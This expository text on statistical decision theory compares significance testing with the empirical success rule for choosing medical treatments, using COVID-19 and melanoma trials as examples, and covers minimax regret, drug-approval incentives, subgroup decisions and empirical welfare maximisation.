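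In their paper on COVID-19 drugs, Manski and Tetenov argue for weighing benefit and harm equally. They allow that a burden of proof on new treatments may be reasonable when standard care is known to give good results, but standard care for COVID-19 had developed in a hurry, and clinical trials had not perfected it. They also argue that a trial is unethical if researchers expect the new treatment to do worse than standard care, so anyone who approves the trial regards the two treatments as on a par beforehand. This argument is less conclusive than the first, because someone can have no reason to expect a worse outcome and still care more about one kind of mistake.

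A planner may also doubt a new treatment without giving mistaken adoption any extra weight. Suppose the planner's prior for the effect is a normal distribution centred 1.645 standard errors below zero, with a standard deviation of one standard error. The posterior mean is then positive only if the new treatment leads by more than 1.645 standard errors in the trial, as in a 5% test. But as the trial grows, the lead this planner requires shrinks faster than the standard error, so the planner would not keep using a 5% test. Such scepticism explains why someone would ask for strong evidence from a small trial, but not why the same significance level should apply to trials of every size.

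Gelman and Mikhaeil mention other reasons to leave things as they are. Change itself has costs, people resent losing control over their lives, and a rule against doing harm may be worth following consistently even where it gives a bad result. A planner can include the cost of change in the welfare score, where others can check its size, but trust and control are harder to quantify.

#### When the applicant knows more than the regulator

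Tetenov offers a stronger defence of deference, based on the incentives of companies that propose new treatments. A company knows more about its drug than the regulator does and profits from approval even if the drug is useless. Suppose a trial costs c and approval is worth b to the company. A company with a useless drug will run the trial if b times the probability of approval exceeds c. If the regulator uses a test that approves useless drugs with probability c/b, the company expects no profit from the trial. A company with a harmful drug has an even lower chance of approval and doesn't run the trial, while a company with a good drug has a higher chance and does. Running several trials and submitting the best result doesn't help a company with a bad drug, because each additional trial costs at least as much as it earns on average.

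The same reasoning makes the maximin criterion usable, when it would otherwise lead a regulator to reject every new treatment whatever the data. A maximin regulator can safely approve drugs that pass the c/b test, because companies with bad drugs never apply. Regulators with a prior over the quality of potential drugs would be a little more lenient, accepting some slightly harmful drugs in order to approve good ones more often. They would move towards the c/b test as they became convinced that almost all potential drugs are bad.

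Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the right significance level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last stage before approval. The lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) get 14.9% by dividing the average trial cost of $119.2 million by the value of approval, about $802 million. They approximate that value by the average cost of developing an approved drug, which an earlier study found to be about equal to average profits. Sales of the top tenth of drugs are 5.5 times the average, and for these the level falls to 2.7%. A single 5% test would therefore be stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lax to deter a company that expected a useless drug to sell as well as the top tenth.

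This gives a reason for significance testing that loss aversion can't provide. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing (2021)* also assumes self-interested researchers, because standard test levels are hard to justify without them. But the reason applies only where approval could attract bad proposals, which isn't a concern when a hospital chooses between two established drugs. Manski and Tetenov accordingly limit their case for weighing benefit and harm equally to trials that compare carefully chosen treatments, involve no financial conflict of interest, and report every outcome that matters to patients.

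## How does the rule compare with significance tests in actual trials?

Doctors who read a clinical trial usually adopt a new treatment only if its advantage over standard care is statistically significant. Manski and Tetenov compared this practice with the empirical success rule, using the designs of three real trials. None of the trials was part of a company's application for drug approval, so the argument for weighing benefit and harm equally should be strongest for them.

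### A small trial of COVID-19 drugs

In early 2020, Cao and colleagues in China randomly assigned 199 adults in hospital with severe COVID-19 to standard care alone or standard care plus lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of HIV drugs. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs had died (19.2%), compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care alone (25.0%). The difference was not statistically significant, as its 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. The patients on the drugs also improved about a day sooner, but that difference was not quite significant either. According to *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials*, the researchers had already raised the sample from 160 to 199 because the earlier result missed significance. They concluded that the drugs had no benefit beyond standard care, and a panel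 of the US National Institutes of Health called the results negative and recommended against using the drugs outside clinical trials.

With 25 deaths under standard care, the result would have been significant only if 13 or fewer patients on the drugs had died, a death rate about half as high. A planner who counted only deaths and followed the empirical success rule would have given the drugs to everyone.

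Manski and Tetenov work out how each rule would perform if researchers ran this trial over and over at given true death rates. Suppose that 25% of patients die under standard care and 15% die with the drugs. The estimated difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and a two-sided 5% test requires a lead of nearly two standard errors, or about 11 points. The true lead is only 10 points, so the observed lead will usually fall short. To get the exact probability, a computer goes through all 10,100 possible pairs of death counts and adds up the probabilities of those where the lead is too small. The total is 57.4%. Each of these trials leaves future patients on a treatment that kills ten more in every hundred, so

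expected loss = 0.574 × 0.10 = 0.0574

The other cells of the table come from the same calculation.

| True death rate with the drugs (25% without) | Test: chance of keeping standard care | Test: expected loss | Empirical success: chance of keeping standard care | Empirical success: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 99.98% | 0.0000 | 94.3% | 0.0057 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.0002 | 79.6% | 0.0102 |
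| 25% | 97.5% | 0 | 51.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 0.0434 | 21.2% | 0.0106 |
| 15% | 57.4% | 0.0574 | 4.2% | 0.0042 |
| 10% | 18.9% | 0.0284 | 0.3% | 0.0004 |

The test does better than the rule when the drugs are harmful, so a planner with strong reason to expect harm could reasonably prefer the test. If the drugs either raise or lower the death rate by 5 percentage points, the test has the lower expected loss only when the probability of a benefit is below about 23%.

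Over all possible death rates, the test has a maximum regret of 0.071. This occurs when 66.1% of patients die under standard care and 54.8% with the drugs, and a planner using the test misses the improvement 62.4% of the time. The empirical success rule's maximum is 0.012. Death rates that high are unusual, but they aren't what separates the rules: with standard care fixed at 25%, the largest losses in the table are 0.0574 and 0.0106. In their slides on the paper, Manski and Tetenov add that the test's maximum loss is 250 times greater when the new treatment is better than when it is worse. (This is the weight K from the previous section, for a two-sided test.)

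| Patients per arm | Maximum regret with a two-sided 5% test | Maximum regret with the empirical success rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1685 | 0.0269 |
| 100 | 0.0705 | 0.0120 |
| 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0054 |
| 4,000 | 0.0115 | 0.0019 |
| 15,000 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |

The test's maximum regret is about six times that of the empirical success rule at every sample size. Since maximum regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a planner using the test needs roughly forty times as many patients to match the rule, or 4,000 per arm instead of 100. A one-sided 5% test is less demanding. Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, puts its maximum regret at about five times the rule's, so it needs about 25 times the sample.

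### Five treatments at once

The Recovery trial in Britain began by comparing four drugs with standard care, and assigned twice as many patients to standard care as to each drug. Its protocol specified Dunnett's test, which compares each drug with standard care and raises the lead a drug needs to pass. This keeps the chance that any drug passes to 5% if none of them works better than standard care.

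Manski and Tetenov model a trial of this kind with 1,500 patients. They assume that a planner using the test picks the drug with the lowest death rate among those that pass, and keeps standard care if none does. In the scenario from the section on near optimality, the results are:

| | Standard care | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
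| True death rate | 25% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Chosen with Dunnett's test | 25.65% | 70.60% | 3.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen with the empirical success rule | 0.02% | 92.95% | 7.03% | 0% | 0% |

Standard care is 10 points worse than drug A, and drug B is 5 points worse, so the expected loss with Dunnett's test is

0.2565 × 0.10 + 0.0375 × 0.05 = 0.0275

compared with 0.0035 for the empirical success rule. That is about 24 more deaths per thousand future patients. Most of the difference comes from trials where drug A leads but not by enough, after which the planner goes back to the third-best treatment. The empirical success rule's usual mistake is to choose drug B, which costs half as much.

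A single scenario could favor either rule, so Manski and Tetenov also searched for each rule's worst case. With this design, maximum regret is 0.0532 for Dunnett's test and 0.0160 for the empirical success rule. The gap is smaller than with two arms because choosing among several promising drugs is hard under either rule. Even so, the empirical success rule has a lower maximum regret with 300 patients in the same proportions (0.0362) than Dunnett's test has with 3,000 (0.0380).

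The arms may be unequal because of Dunnett's test, for which statisticians recommend a larger control group. The unequal sizes slightly lower the test's maximum regret, from 0.0563 to 0.0532, but slightly raise that of the empirical success rule. The researchers eventually stopped Recovery's arms at different times and analysed each drug as if it had been tested in a two-arm trial, so these figures describe the trial's original plan.

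### How large should a trial be?

Researchers usually choose the size of a trial with a power calculation. They name a difference that would matter to patients and enrol enough people to have a good chance, typically 80% or 90%, of a significant result if the true difference is that large. International guidelines for drug trials give the conventional limits as 5% for Type I errors and 10–20% for Type II errors. Critics call smaller trials "underpowered" and sometimes unethical, arguing that they expose patients to risk without answering the question.

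Manski and Tetenov object that the theory of testing gives no reason for these error rates and ignores how much harm each error does. It was also designed for choices between two treatments. Their calculations also show that power at one difference is a poor guide to losses at others. A one-sided 5% test needs 309 patients per arm to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power. The expected loss at that difference is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, but the maximum regret is 0.0338, because the test misses smaller differences much more often. Raising the power to 90% takes 427 patients per arm and halves the loss at 10 points, but lowers the maximum regret by only about a seventh, to 0.0291. Tetenov also reports a suspicion that researchers often choose the "important" difference to justify a sample size they had already settled on for other reasons.

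MSLT-II, the melanoma trial from the earlier sections, followed the convention. Its designers wanted an 83% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in three-year survival from melanoma, which required 1,925 patients. They enrolled 1,939 and assigned 971 to surgery and 968 to observation.

Suppose a trial is designed so that a two-sided 5% test detects a true 5-point difference 83% of the time. The test requires a lead of more than 1.96 standard errors, and passing it 83% of the time requires a true lead about 0.95 standard errors beyond that. Five points must therefore equal about 2.91 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.7 points. If the true difference is 2.8 points, a planner who relies on the test will miss it about 63% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.028 × 0.63 ≈ 0.018. This is about twice the loss of 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085 that the designers accepted at a 5-point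 difference.

*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* calculates that if doctors follow the empirical success rule instead, 244 patients per arm are enough to keep regret within 0.0085 for any rates of survival and lymphedema, with a weight of 0.2 on lymphedema. That is 488 patients in total, about a quarter of the 1,939 enrolled. A planner who could rule out some of those rates might need fewer. A smaller trial costs less, finishes sooner and involves fewer hospitals. Alternatively, researchers could have used the same 1,939 patients to compare more treatments.

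The saving depends on doctors changing how they read trials. With 244 patients per arm, the standard error would have been about 3.4 points, and doctors who kept to the 5% test would have missed a 5-point difference in survival about 69% of the time. Researchers who expect their readers to look for significance therefore have a good reason to run large trials, even if they otherwise agree with Manski and Tetenov.

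### What later trials found

*Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,616 patients given lopinavir–ritonavir with 3,424 given usual care. Within 28 days, 374 patients on the drugs (23%) and 767 on usual care (22%) had died. The empirical success rule would have chosen usual care because its observed death rate was lower. The difference was not statistically significant, since the ratio of the death rates was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.17.

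The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial had a similar result. In its interim results, summarised in *Remdesivir in treating hospitalized patients with COVID-19*, 9.7% of the 1,411 patients assigned to the drugs died, compared with 10.3% of their controls. The WHO had already ended that arm of the trial in July 2020 because the drugs produced "little or no reduction" in deaths. A later review, *Efficacy of antiviral therapies for COVID-19*, covers nine randomised trials that included the drugs, and patients on the drugs did not do significantly better in any of them.

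This counts only slightly against the rule. A useless drug would lead by 5.8 points or more in about one of every six trials as small as the Chinese one, and when death rates are equal, a planner using the empirical success rule adopts the drug about half the time. Maximum regret already includes these cases, and they add no expected deaths because patients are equally likely to die on either treatment. If Recovery's small difference of 0.7 points was real, adopting the drugs would have caused about seven extra deaths per thousand patients until the better evidence arrived. A planner using the test would have avoided these deaths, but would also have kept standard care 57% of the time if the drugs had saved ten lives per hundred patients.

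Remdesivir, another antiviral, is an example in the rule's favour. In an early American trial, 7.1% of patients on remdesivir died within 14 days, compared with 11.9% of the others. The difference was not quite significant, so the researchers drew no conclusion about deaths. They reported a significantly faster recovery, and regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union approved the drug. According to *Remdesivir and three other drugs for hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (2022), chance had put more patients with a good prognosis on remdesivir in that trial, and the unadjusted analysis exaggerated how much the drug sped up recovery. In Solidarity's final results, 14.5% of the 4,146 patients assigned to remdesivir died, compared with 15.6% of the 4,129 controls. The early trial was right that fewer patients died on remdesivir, but the difference it found was about four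 times too large.

Two drugs are far too few to judge between the rules. Comparing them properly would take the records of many trials with promising but insignificant results, including trials of drugs that nobody studied again, and even then the answer would depend on how often new drugs work. The two cases suggest that planners shouldn't read an early lead as an estimate of the benefit. The empirical success rule uses only the sign of the lead, but the planner also has to know what the drug costs.

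### The cost of switching

A planner who adopts a useless drug pays for it, exposes patients to side effects and may have to retrain staff. Lopinavir–ritonavir also interacts dangerously with some common medicines, and the Recovery trial excluded patients who were taking them. A fair objection to the COVID-19 calculations is that they count only deaths and ignore all this.

The planner can include these costs in the welfare score, as with other costs of change. If the burden of a course of the drugs on patients and the health service is as bad as two deaths per hundred patients, the planner adopts the drugs when survival in the trial is more than 2 percentage points higher with them. With that threshold, the planner would still have adopted lopinavir–ritonavir after the Chinese trial, but not after Recovery. The planner divides a one-off cost, such as training, among all the patients who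 will benefit.

A significance test is a poor substitute for this calculation because the lead it requires depends on the size of the trial. At a death rate of 25%, the required lead is about 12 points with 100 patients per arm and just under 2 points with 4,000. So after a small trial, a doctor relying on the test may refuse a drug worth several times its cost, and after a large one, may adopt a drug that isn't worth its cost.

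### Drug approval

The previous section explained why a regulator might use a significance test to discourage companies from testing bad drugs. The same figures show what could happen if a regulator followed the empirical success rule. A useless drug would lead in half of all trials. With approval worth $802 million to the company and a trial costing $119.2 million, the expected profit from testing a useless drug would be

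0.5 × 802 − 119.2 ≈ $282 million

With a 5% test, the same company would expect to lose about $79 million. The calculations for a single trial leave out this large number of applications because they take the drug as given.

Tetenov shows that the argument also applies, with some further assumptions, when companies are unsure whether their drugs work. But once the test is strict enough to make useless drugs unprofitable, making it stricter only lowers the chance of approval for good ones, so the argument doesn't support the strictest possible test. A regulator committed to the 5% convention can change the incentives instead, as the US Orphan Drug Act does by reducing the cost of trials for rare diseases and raising the reward for approval.

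*Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2021) excludes regulatory trials from its recommendation because of these incentives. Lopinavir–ritonavir was already on the market for HIV, and public bodies funded the Recovery trial, so this concern hardly applies to that trial.

The case for Dunnett's test also depends on researchers' incentives. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* finds that corrections for multiple tests are appropriate to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number of hypotheses tested. If costs rise in proportion to that number, no correction is needed. Every extra arm in a trial like Recovery needs its own patients, which suggests that even researchers with a stake in the results would need only a modest correction.

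### Decisions that are hard to undo

The calculations treat each trial as the last one. More evidence often follows, and a planner might prefer to wait for it if adopting a treatment is hard to reverse. But patients treated in the meantime would get standard care, which may be worse. For patients treated before the next trial's results are available, the planner faces the same decision as before, but it affects fewer people. The case for waiting is strong mainly when adopting the treatment would prevent the next trial.

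The Recovery trial did not randomise patients whose doctors thought that lopinavir–ritonavir was definitely indicated. If most British doctors had come to think so after the Chinese trial, Recovery would have had far fewer patients to enrol and might have taken much longer to find that the drugs were useless. The US panel's advice to use the drugs only within trials protected against this delay, and dividing patients at random between the treatments would do so too.

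Significance tests can keep a treatment in use after later evidence favors stopping it. Suppose the Chinese trial had reached significance by luck and the drugs had become standard care. Doctors would then have looked to Recovery to decide whether to withdraw them. Patients without the drugs died slightly less often in that trial, but the difference was nowhere near significant, so doctors who followed the test would have kept prescribing the drugs, while those who followed the empirical success rule would have stopped. Manski and Tetenov concede that nobody has yet worked out how to calculate maximum regret for a sequence of trials with either rule.

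The irreversibility of removing lymph nodes is less of a problem for individual patients than it looks, because a trial that compares surgery with observation already includes the benefit of being able to operate later. Some of the patients under observation will go on to have surgery.

### Patients unlike those in the trial

Patients in trials have to meet entry criteria and give their consent, so the results may not hold for everyone a planner has to treat. Let κ be the share of the population that the trial could not have enrolled. If their responses could be anything at all, the 2015 paper on trial design gives this upper limit on the empirical success rule's maximum regret:

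(1 − κ) × (limit for the people the trial represents) + κV

where V is again the range of the outcome. With survival as the outcome and κ at 5%, the second term is 0.05, however many patients enrol. That is four times the rule's whole maximum regret from sampling error with 100 patients per arm. Enlarging the trial to 4,000 per arm would lower the sampling part from about 0.012 to 0.002 and leave the 0.05 untouched, so the money would be better spent on recruiting a wider range of patients.

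The limit is deliberately pessimistic, but remdesivir shows that a treatment could plausibly help some patients and harm others. In Solidarity, among patients not on a ventilator at the start, 11.9% of those assigned to remdesivir died, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Among those already on a ventilator, the figures were 42.1% and 38.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Requiring significance would not help a planner whose patients differ from the trial's, because a significant result in different patients is no better a guide than an insignificant one. Keeping standard care is safer only if there is separate evidence that it works for the people the trial left out.

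## Should each group of people get its own decision?

A planner who looks only at the overall result of the Solidarity trial gives remdesivir to everyone. If the planner instead applies the empirical success rule separately to patients on and off ventilators, those on ventilators don't get the drug, because they died more often with it than without it. Manski proposed this procedure, the conditional empirical success rule, in his 2004 paper.

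If the planner knew how each group responds, deciding separately could never be worse than deciding jointly, because the planner could always choose the same treatment for both groups. But a trial has a limited number of patients, and dividing them into groups leaves fewer to inform each decision. Suppose that half of all patients are young and half are old, and that a trial has one young and one old patient on each treatment. The better treatment cures 75% of patients and the worse one 25%, so choosing the worse one means 50 fewer recoveries per hundred patients.

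| | Regret with separate decisions | Regret with one decision for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment is better for young and old | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Different treatments are better for young and old | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Pooling the two groups helps when they respond alike, because the planner can learn from twice as many patients. But if they respond in opposite ways, any single treatment for both groups is wrong for half the population.

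### Manski's bound

Manski put this trade-off into a single bound on maximum regret, which Opocher writes as the sum of two terms. The approximation term is the loss from treating different groups alike, and the estimation term is the loss from sampling error. Let V again be the range of the outcome. Suppose the planner pools several groups, and let s be the largest share of people who could be in the minority if some of the groups needed A and the rest needed B. Let p be a group's share of the pool, and n_A and n_B the numbers of its members on each treatment. Then

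maximum regret ≤ V × s + 0.30V × √(sum of p²(1/n_A + 1/n_B) over the groups)

A planner who makes several such pools averages this expression over them, weighting each pool by the number of people in it. The first term is zero if every group has its own decision, and the second is zero if the data are unlimited.

In the smallest case there are two equally common groups, the outcome runs from 0 to 1, and the trial has one subject per group and arm. For a planner who pools, s is 0.5. The corresponding state is one where B cures all the young and none of the old, while A does the opposite. Either treatment then cures half the population, separate decisions would cure everybody, and a larger trial doesn't help a planner who insists on a joint decision. For a planner who decides separately, the bound is 0.30 × √2 ≈ 0.43. Four subjects are therefore enough for separate decisions to have a lower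 maximum regret than pooling could achieve with four million. (The actual maximum for separate decisions with a yes-or-no outcome is only 0.125, as in the earlier example of ties.)

The number of groups makes little difference. With n subjects per group and arm, the bound for separate decisions is 0.43/√n for any number of equally common groups. Even with a hundred such groups, one subject per group and arm is enough for separate decisions.

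Pooling loses less when one group is small. If that group makes up 10% of the population, the loss is at most 0.10. Separate decisions guarantee a smaller loss than that with 30 subjects per arm, only three of whom belong to the small group. Few doctors would base a decision on three patients per arm, but a bad decision for a tenth of the population lowers the average outcome only slightly.

The comparison favors separate decisions in one respect. It judges each rule by its own worst case, and the worst case for pooling is a rare kind of treatment that cures everyone in one group and no one in the other.

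### Subgroups that miss significance

Researchers often report a separate result for a subgroup only if it is statistically significant. Manski concluded from his calculations that planners and researchers are "too conservative" in using subgroup information.

Suppose B cures 60% of the young and A cures 40%, and the rates are reversed among the old. A trial with 48 patients per group and arm, 192 in all, estimates the difference in cure rates within each group with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The true difference is two standard errors, so each group's result reaches significance only about half the time. If the researchers publish only the overall cure rates, which are truly 50% for both treatments, half the population will get the worse treatment, and regret is 0.10. A planner who saw each group's cure rates would choose wrongly for a group 2.3% of the time, and regret would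 be below 0.005. Even with one patient per group and arm, separate decisions have a regret of 0.08 with these true cure rates.

There is good reason to be suspicious of subgroup results, though. Suppose a trial reports results by star sign, and B is truly better than A by 1.5 standard errors within each of the twelve signs. Over the whole trial, B's true advantage is more than five standard errors. Yet in 56% of such trials, the results will favor A for at least one sign, and a planner who follows the conditional empirical success rule will give A to everyone born under that sign. Doctors would refuse to do this because star signs have no bearing on how drugs work. Manski's bound doesn't use this kind of knowledge, since it allows every combination of effects across groups.

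Researchers can also mislead a planner by trying many ways of dividing the patients and publishing the one with the most striking results. The regret calculations assume that the planner fixes the groups before seeing the data. Reporting the results for every group protects against this selective publishing better than reporting only the significant results.

### When nothing links the groups

Stoye (2009) worked out the exact minimax-regret rule when any combination of effects across groups is possible. The rule treats each group separately, using only that group's data. If every group has some data, pooling data across groups is never minimax-regret optimal.

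The reason is that the opponent in the game can toss a separate coin for each group to decide which treatment is better there. The results for young patients then contain no information about old patients, so the planner's best reply is to ignore those results when deciding for the old. This holds even if the trial has a thousand young patients and two old ones.

The result becomes strange as the number of groups grows. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a patient define more than a million groups, so a trial with 10,000 patients leaves over 99% of them empty. With a continuous trait, such as blood pressure measured to any number of decimals, practically every future patient belongs to a group that the trial did not sample. As far as the planner knows, the effect in such a group could be anything from −1 to 1, so the minimax-regret formula U/(U − L) gives B to half of the patients. If the planner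 knows that A cures 30% of patients at every blood pressure, the share given B is 70%. The trial results do not affect either share. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, points out that in this case the lowest achievable maximum regret does not fall as the sample grows.

But minimax regret only allows the planner to ignore the data in this way and doesn't require it. Take yes-or-no outcomes, equal arms and two treatments of unknown quality. Let x be the average loss if everybody gets B, which falls on the people who do better on A, and y the average loss if everybody gets A. An even split that ignores the data has a regret of (x + y)/2. The empirical success rule applied to the whole trial has a regret of qx + (1 − q)y, where q is the probability that it selects B. If B is better on average, y is larger than x and q is above one half, so the empirical success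 rule has the lower regret. The same is true if A is better on average, and if the two are equally good on average, the rules tie. Both rules have a maximum regret of 0.5, but the even split is not admissible. A planner who can't say anything about how blood pressure matters should therefore still pool the trial's results and follow them.

### Limiting how far groups can differ

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls the earlier result "pathological" and removes it by assuming a limit on how much a trait can change average outcomes. Pooling all the groups is minimax-regret optimal when the limit is small enough, and deciding separately for each group is optimal when it is large enough. Nobody knows the exact rule for limits in between.

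Ishihara and Kurisu (2022), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, offer a rule for this middle range. Let γ be the most by which any group's effect can differ from the average effect across groups. Their planner computes, for each group,

w × (the group's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average of all groups' estimates)

and gives the group B if the result is positive. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. With w = 1 the planner decides separately, and with w = 0 the planner pools.

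A lower w makes the blended estimate less noisy but can shift it in the wrong direction by up to (1 − w)γ. The shift acts like the threshold in Tetenov's calculation for a planner who favours one treatment. If s is the standard error of the blended estimate and G is the function from that calculation, the group's maximum regret is at most

s × G((1 − w)γ/s)

Ishihara and Kurisu choose the w that minimises this expression, because finding the w that minimises maximum regret itself is hard when there are many groups.

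The trade-off is clearest with a very large number of equally common groups, each with the same standard error σ. A planner who pools the groups learns the average effect almost exactly. In the worst state, half the groups have an effect of +γ and half have −γ, so the average is zero. Half the people lose γ whichever treatment everybody gets, so maximum regret is γ/2. With separate decisions, maximum regret is still 0.17σ, because all the groups could have the worst-case effect of 0.75σ. In the table, γ and regret are in multiples of σ.

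| Limit γ | Maximum regret, pooling | Maximum regret, separate | Upper limit on regret, blended | Weight w on the group's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.084 | 0.19 |
| 0.34 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1.00 |

With 50 patients per group and arm and cure rates near one half, σ is 10 percentage points. Pooling then beats separate decisions if no group's effect can be more than 3.4 points from the average. If effects can be more than 7.5 points from the average, the blended rule is the same as deciding separately. Between these two limits, blending lowers maximum regret by at most about a quarter.

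The advantage is less certain with few groups. When all groups have the same standard error, Ishihara and Kurisu prove that the blended rule is never worse than separate decisions and that it beats pooling if γ is above 0.68σ. But the blended rule differs from separate decisions only if γ is below 0.75(1 − 1/K)σ, where K is the number of groups. With ten groups or fewer, no γ satisfies both conditions. In their calculations for two groups, pooling does better for some values of γ.

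#### Who sets the limit?

Ishihara and Kurisu apply their rule to the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment that randomly offered training to job seekers. They divide the applicants into 24 groups by race, sex, marital status and recent work, and estimate how much the programme raised each group's earnings over 30 months, minus its cost of $774 per person. None of the 24 estimates differs significantly from zero, so a planner who required significance for each group would train nobody. The average of the estimates is about $541, so a planner who pools the groups trains everybody. A planner who decides separately for each group trains no group with a negative estimate. With γ = $500, the blended rule trains some of those groups, but with γ = $1,000 it trains none of them.

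The planner can't choose between these two limits from the data alone. Ishihara and Kurisu calculate that if training had the same effect on every group, sampling error alone would typically produce a gap of about $10,000 between the highest and lowest estimates. The actual gap is $7,489, so the experiment is compatible with no differences between groups and also with differences of several thousand dollars. The planner has to judge, from knowledge of how training works, how much race or marital status could plausibly matter.

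If the planner's guess for γ is too high, the blended rule still does no worse than separate decisions when the groups' standard errors are similar. If the guess is too low, the planner pools the groups too much and can do worse.

### Restricting the rules instead

A planner who won't assume anything about how the groups are related can limit the set of rules. Legislators usually prefer a simple rule, such as "train everyone who earned less than $10,000 last year", to a different decision for every combination of age, income and schooling. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, proposed empirical welfare maximisation for such cases. The planner lists the acceptable rules, uses the trial to estimate the average welfare each would produce, and adopts the one with the highest estimate.

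One trial is enough to evaluate every rule on the list. For a given rule, the planner keeps the subjects whose treatment in the trial matches the one the rule would give them. The planner weights each of their outcomes by one divided by the probability of that treatment in the trial, to make up for the dropped subjects. In the job-training experiment, two thirds of applicants were offered training, so the weight is 1.5 for subjects who were offered it and 3 for those who were not. The sum of the weighted outcomes, divided by the total number of subjects, estimates average welfare under the rule. The conditional empirical success rule is the special case in which the list contains every possible combination of groups to treat.

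The list can reflect legal and political limits. It can exclude rules that treat the rich but not the poor, or that treat different shares of each race. If there are places for only a tenth of the population, the planner can restrict the list to rules that treat no more than a tenth.

Tetenov's 2017 slides use the job-training data to compare several rules based only on years of education and earnings before the programme. Training everybody gains an estimated $383 per applicant after subtracting the $774 cost.

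| How the planner chooses whom to train | Share trained | Estimated gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression forecasts for each person | 96% | $466 |
| Best single cutoff on each trait | 83% | $687 |
| Best straight line through the two traits | 90% | $712 |
| Flexible regression forecasts for each person | 69% | $1,257 |

The last figure is the highest but also the least reliable. Each rule's gain was estimated from the same data used to choose the rule, and a more flexible method can fit more of the chance variation in those data. Even for the best straight line, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532. The rule behind the last figure would also be hard to write into a regulation.

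#### How fast regret falls

The size of the list determines how much data the planner needs. Kitagawa and Tetenov measure that size by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of people, with suitably chosen traits, whom the rules on the list can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. A list of rules that each treat everyone below some income has a VC dimension of 1. For any one person, the list includes a rule that treats them and a rule that doesn't, but no rule treats the richer of two people and not the poorer. The dimension is 3 for rules that divide people by a straight line through two traits, and K for rules that can treat any combination of K groups.

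If v is the VC dimension and n the number of subjects, maximum regret is at most a constant times V√(v/n), divided by the smallest probability of either treatment in the trial. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen rule's estimated welfare is at least as high as that of the truly best rule on the list. The chosen rule can therefore be worse only if the planner has overestimated its welfare or underestimated the best rule's. Regret is at most twice the largest estimation error for any rule on the list, and this error is of the order √(v/n) by results from statistical learning theory.

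Halving maximum regret therefore takes four times as many subjects, as with the plain empirical success rule. Keeping it constant when the VC dimension is four times as large also takes four times as many. No other method can improve on this rate, because with at least 16v subjects, every rule that uses the data has a maximum regret of at least about 0.03V√(v/n). The theorem doesn't give a useful sample size, because the constant in the upper bound is unspecified. Tetenov's slides list as open questions whether these rules are admissible and how close they come to the lowest possible maximum regret in small samples.

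Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid Stoye's discouraging result by measuring regret against the best rule on the list, whereas Stoye measures it against the best decision for every value of the trait. Suppose training helps the middle third of the income range by 0.3 and harms everyone else by 0.3. Training only the middle third would gain 0.10 on average. If the list contains only rules that train everyone below some income, the best of them gains nothing, so a planner who trains nobody has no regret by Kitagawa and Tetenov's standard. The missing 0.10 is an approximation error like the one in Manski's bound, and the planner who draws up the list has to judge whether it is acceptable.

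A longer list of candidate rules reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) uses the data to help choose among lists, with a penalty on the more complex ones. But if the trait is continuous and the list has infinite VC dimension, nobody can guarantee any rate at which maximum regret falls without assuming more about the population.

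The same approach works when the planner has to estimate each person's chance of having received the treatment from records, provided that treatment was as good as random among people with the same recorded traits. Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee is generally weaker in this case, because errors in the estimated chances make regret fall more slowly as the sample grows. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) recovers the √(v/n) rate, under some technical conditions, by combining the estimated chances with forecasts of each person's outcome.

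## Does the rule survive when the study is biased or incomplete?

Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee for records fails if, for example, doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked strong and didn't record that. More records then only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number. Trials can also give the wrong answer when their patients differ from the ones the planner will treat. Opocher points out that the usual minimax guarantees assume the two populations are the same.

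To drop that assumption, let γ now be the effect the study would find with unlimited data, and let τ be the effect in the population the planner will treat. The estimate is normally distributed around γ with standard error σ, and the planner knows only that τ lies within k of γ. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, use this model for a sound trial that drew its patients from a different population. Enrolling more patients shrinks σ but does not change k.

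Patients who don't take their assigned treatment create the same problem. Suppose 5% of those assigned to B never take it, nobody assigned to A gets B, and the outcome is yes-or-no. The trial then estimates the effect of assigning B, which leaves out whatever B would have done for the 5%. Their average outcome could change by at most 1, so the effect of everybody taking B lies within 0.05 of the study's effect, and k is 0.05. (If the planner can only offer B, and future patients will refuse it just as often, the effect of assignment is the right target and k is zero.)

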